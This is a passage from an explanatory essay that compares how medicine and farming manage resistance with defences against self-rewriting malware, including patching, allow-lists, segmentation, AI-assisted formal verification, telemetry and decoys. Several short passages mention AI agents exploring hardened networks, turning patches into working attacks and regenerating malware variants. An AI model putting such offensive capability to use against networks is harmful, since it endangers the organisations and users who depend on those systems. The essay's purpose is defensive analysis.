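| Marek's disease in chickens | Early action | Vaccinated birds still carried and spread the virus, which undermined two generations of vaccines |
| Redmouth disease in farmed fish | Many targets | Single mutations were enough, in four separate lineages |
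| Hepatitis B | Many targets | Protection depends almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids |
| Pneumococcus | Many targets | One strain type exchanged genes with a type the vaccine didn't cover |
| Whooping cough (newer vaccines) | Probably both | Strains that lack one of the vaccine's few target proteins became more common |

This explanation fits the known cases, but Kennedy and Read devised it after the fact. Existing vaccines may also be a biased sample, because developers have struggled to make vaccines against pathogens that vary a lot, such as HIV and malaria. Influenza changes so quickly, even without vaccination, that its vaccine needs regular updates, much as a learned detector does.

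### Defences that ignore what malware looks like

Part of the vaccine's advantage doesn't carry over to malware. A vaccine reduces the supply of mutants by keeping the pathogen population small, but a rebuild loop can make just as many variants even if the malware infects one computer or none. Preventing infections would reduce the number of variants only for malware that changes as it spreads, as PROMPTFLUX was meant to.

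The other advantages carry over better. A company can stop malware before it gains a foothold, using several unrelated measures that don't require recognising it. The table shows how five such measures would affect the fake invoice.

| Measure | Effect on the fake invoice | How an attack can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Patching (installing repairs for known flaws) | It can't use a repaired flaw to start itself | It uses an unrepaired flaw, or the user starts it |
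| Allow-list of approved programs | It doesn't run, however often the attacker rewrites it | The attacker misuses an approved program |
| Limited privileges | It can encrypt only the files that this user may change | Those files may be the valuable ones |
| Network segmentation (dividing a network into separate parts) | It can't reach computers in other departments | The attacker steals an administrator's login |
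| Memory-safe or formally verified code | Whole classes of flaw are missing from the programs it attacks | Other kinds of flaw remain |

Allow-lists come closest to making generative rewriting pointless, because every rewritten version is an unapproved program. But a list that accepted every program with a valid publisher's certificate would have let in the fake recipe app that Unit 42 found. A stricter list also blocks legitimate new software until somebody approves it, which is tolerable on a cash register but much less so on a programmer's laptop.

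Segmenting a network can stop malware from spreading even if its disguise improves moderately. Say an infected computer can reach 20 others, and the malware infects 10% of them. Each infection causes two more, so the outbreak grows. If the company divides the network so that each computer can reach only five others, each infection causes an average of 0.5 more, and the outbreak dies out. It would still die out if a better disguise raised the success rate to 15%. Kennedy and Read describe a similar effect in early treatment, where a pathogen too scarce to spread gains little from slightly higher resistance.

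That calculation applies better to a worm than to an attacker who explores the network and chooses where to go next. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that AI agents can do this even on a hardened network, at least when nobody is defending it.

### Slow patches and stolen passwords

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual study of security breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that in the latest edition, software flaws were the most common way into a network for the first time in 19 years, ahead of stolen login details. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to exploit, down from 38%. According to CPO Magazine, the average time to install a patch had grown by almost two weeks, and the researchers blamed slow patching more than help from AI.

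AI may matter more in the next edition, because the latest one covers incidents only up to October 2025. Google has since found an attacker who could turn a new patch into a working attack without human help. Each patch shows attackers where the flaw is, so a company that takes weeks to install a patch may be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

Attackers still got in through software flaws in only 31% of the incidents. Perfect patching would therefore have blocked the entry route in at most that share, and some of the attackers would presumably have found another. Phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, was succeeding more often.

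Patching or verified code would not have stopped GTG-20006's operators from using stolen logins, because a fully patched computer still accepts a stolen password. Requiring a second proof of identity makes a stolen password less useful, but Schrom and colleagues warn that it may also make users more careless about choosing passwords.

### Software with proofs

Many serious flaws are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers can sometimes use these errors to run their own code. The newsletter article *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory-safety errors, but that figure is best known from large products such as Microsoft's and may not hold for all software. Memory-safe programming languages prevent most of these errors, but much existing software is written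 in older languages.

Formal verification can help with this older software. A person specifies exactly what a program must or must not do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that it complies. This work used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

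The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. The number of possible 64-megabyte inputs has over 100 million digits, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny sample. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers restated 239 such tests as claims that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks.

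The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During the work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a memory-safety error, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. These fixes help defenders immediately, but only on computers whose owners install them.

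The security guarantee for the 123 libraries covers only the tested entry points on a simplified model of a computer, where each program runs one thread and loads no outside code, and the hardware has no faults. The modelled chip is a RISC-V design, which few office computers use.

Other researchers are extending proofs to more common chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published machine-checked proof of how a complete program of a common type behaves on Linux and x86, the chip design in most desktop computers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs of security properties for the unmodified library behind the messaging app Signal, on the type of chip that most phones use. These 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and chip description that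 people have to trust.

Errors can remain in anything a proof assumes to be correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz tests on a verified version of the compression library zlib found a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software that the program relied on.

A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as showing one customer another customer's invoices. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Anthropic tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Proofs can also rule out logic bugs, but only if somebody has written down the rule the program must follow.

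None of these projects measured whether verified code leads to fewer infections. The argument for verified code is that malware can't exploit a flaw that no longer exists, however much it rewrites itself. Attackers would have to look for other flaws or rely more on deceiving people.

### Counting what gets through

Doctors use resistance surveillance to learn which drugs are failing. Laboratories grow bacteria from patients, test them against a standard set of drugs and report the share that survives each one. They can find the bacteria whether or not a drug works, so they can measure failure directly.

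Security companies mostly count the infections they catch, using telemetry, the detection records that their products automatically send back from customers' computers. If a detector catches 950 of 1,000 infections one month and 500 of 1,000 the next, after attackers have learned to evade it, the number of detections nearly halves, which could look like a fall in infections.

| Source | What it measures | How fast | What it misses |
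|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance surveillance | Share of sampled bacteria that resist each drug | Days for one patient, often a year or more for national figures | Patients whom nobody samples |
| Shared telemetry | Malware that detectors recognise | Minutes to hours | Malware that no product recognises |
| Incident reports | Attacks that victims discover and report | Weeks to years | Undiscovered and unreported attacks |
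| Rescanning stored files | Malware that a detector missed at first and others later recognised | Weeks to months | Files that nobody collected or has yet recognised |

Incident reports include attacks that every detector missed, but they arrive late. Verizon's 2026 report appeared in May and covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so they were roughly six to 18 months old by then. A rebuild loop could have replaced its malware many times in that period. These reports are therefore more useful for deciding which kinds of defence to pay for than for updating a detector.

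Rescanning is the closest equivalent to a laboratory's resistance test. A company keeps a sample of new files, scans them again months later, and calculates what share of the malware its detector missed on the first day. If 400 files turn out to be malicious and the detector originally flagged 360, it missed at least 10%. The true miss rate may be higher because the best-hidden malware may never enter the sample. Joyce and colleagues used the same principle to collect the initially missed files in EMBER2024.

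Surveillance can also start before release. *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (Kennedy and Read, 2020) proposes using samples already being collected in vaccine trials to judge how likely the virus is to evolve resistance. Developers could similarly examine the malware that gets past a trial version of a detector. If most of it uses the same trick, attackers will probably find that trick soon after release.

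### Refuges for susceptible insects

Some strategies deliberately leave part of the susceptible population alive. Bt crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce a protein that kills certain insects. To slow resistance, farmers plant refuges of ordinary crops nearby, where susceptible insects can survive.

The strategy works best when resistance is recessive, so that an insect needs two resistant copies of a gene to survive on the Bt crop. If one copy in 1,000 is resistant, the expected number of survivors among a million caterpillars is

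1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1.

If a refuge supplies 50,000 susceptible moths, the lone survivor will almost certainly mate with one of them. Their offspring inherit only one copy of the resistance gene and die on the Bt crop. Without a refuge, the few survivors from different fields would mate with each other, and all their offspring would be resistant.

Experience with the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, fits this reasoning. It stayed susceptible for years in Arizona, where growers planted refuges, but became resistant in India, where few did. Other differences between the two places may also have contributed.

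### Keeping a tumour in check

Adaptive therapy applies a related idea to cancer. Standard treatment kills as many cancer cells as the patient can bear, which frees the resistant ones from competition. In adaptive therapy, doctors pause the drug while many drug-sensitive cells are still alive, so that those cells hold back the resistant ones.

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, describe this competition with an equation. With *S* sensitive cells and *R* resistant ones, and no more than *K* that the body can support, the growth rate of the resistant population per cell is proportional to

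1 − (*R* + *αS*) ÷ *K*,

where *α* is how strongly a sensitive cell holds back resistant cells, compared with another resistant cell. Take *K* as 10,000, *α* as 1 and *R* as 100. With 9,000 sensitive cells present, the resistant ones grow at 9% of their maximum rate. If the drug kills every sensitive cell, they grow at 99%, which is 11 times as fast.

The team tested the approach on 17 men with advanced prostate cancer. The men stopped taking the drug abiraterone when their level of PSA, a blood protein that indicates tumour size, had fallen by more than half, and restarted when it returned to its original level.

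| | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous treatment (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Share of time without the drug | 46% | None planned |

The differences are large, but the trial was small and not randomised. The researchers used medical records to find a comparison group of men who had chosen continuous treatment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In *Response to Mistry*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) had earlier replied to three criticisms of how they analysed and reported the trial.

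Treatment breaks alone don't seem to be enough. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reports that hormone treatment with breaks on a fixed schedule made little or no difference to outcomes. Zhang and colleagues attribute one such failure to the eight months of continuous treatment before the first break. In their simulations, those eight months of treatment killed nearly all the treatment-sensitive cells.

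*Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026) lists competition between sensitive and resistant cells and a reliable way to track the tumour as requirements of the method. Ideally, resistant cells should also be less fit than sensitive ones when the drug is absent. *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues, 2025) found that the method worked with another drug because the resistant cells were less fit. The mouse study *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* reports limits to the method, so the conditions don't hold equally well in every cancer.

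### Why tolerated malware doesn't help

Refuges work only if susceptible insects mate with resistant ones, and adaptive therapy works only if sensitive cells compete with resistant ones. Malware variants seldom do either. An attacker with an undetected version copies it without mixing it with detectable ones, so the copies are as hard to detect as the original. Several pieces of malware can usually run on the same computer without interfering with each other.

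Cryptocurrency miners, which use the victim's processor to earn money, are a partial exception. They compete for processing time, and some remove their rivals. In theory, a company could leave a known miner running to drive out unknown ones. But the company would pay for the electricity the miner used, and a new miner might still displace it.

Undefended computers might also slow the arms race, because some attackers wouldn't bother to improve their malware if they had easy victims. But a rebuild loop lets attackers improve malware with little effort, and they could use the undefended computers to reach defended ones.

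A decoy system is the nearest useful counterpart to a refuge. It looks like an ordinary computer but holds nothing of value. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so almost any activity on it is suspicious. Schrom and colleagues note that defenders sometimes let an infected system keep running while preventing it from doing harm. A decoy lets them do this without risking a real victim's data. While the malware seems to be succeeding there, the attacker has less reason to replace it, and defenders can study it.

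If 5% of the machines on a network are decoys and an intruder tries ten at random, the chance of touching at least one decoy is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A hurried AI agent might try many more machines, which would make it easier to catch with decoys. But a careful spy may go straight to one mail server, and some malware that checks for sandboxes could learn to recognise decoys. Decoys inform defenders and delay attackers, but they don't have the evolutionary effect of a refuge because they don't preserve detectable malware elsewhere.

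The table rates how well each strategy for managing resistance carries over to malware.

| Strategy in medicine or farming | Counterpart against malware | Transfer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Patching, allow-lists, limited privileges, segmentation, verified code | Good | A new disguise doesn't get malware past them |
| Combining drugs | Several different detectors on each computer | Good | A variant has to evade all of them, if their weaknesses differ |
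| Mixing drugs across patients | Different detectors on different computers | Partial | It limits attacks that spread, but a spy may need only one computer |
| Cycling drugs | Switching detectors on a schedule | Poor | Stored disguises still work when a detector returns |
| Exploiting collateral sensitivity | Pairing detectors with opposite weaknesses | Partial | Attackers can look for a disguise that fools both |
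| Using drugs less | Running detectors less | Poor | Infected computers rarely recover on their own |
| Limiting bacteria's exposure to drugs | Revealing less about each detection | Partial | Attackers can test many products privately |
| Reserving some drugs | Holding some detectors back | Partial | An unused detector goes out of date |
| Resistance surveillance | Telemetry, incident reports and rescanning | Partial | Malware that nobody recognises stays out of the count |
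| Refuges | Leaving some computers undefended | Poor | Variants don't interbreed |
| Adaptive therapy | Tolerating known malware | Poor | Variants rarely compete for the same computer |
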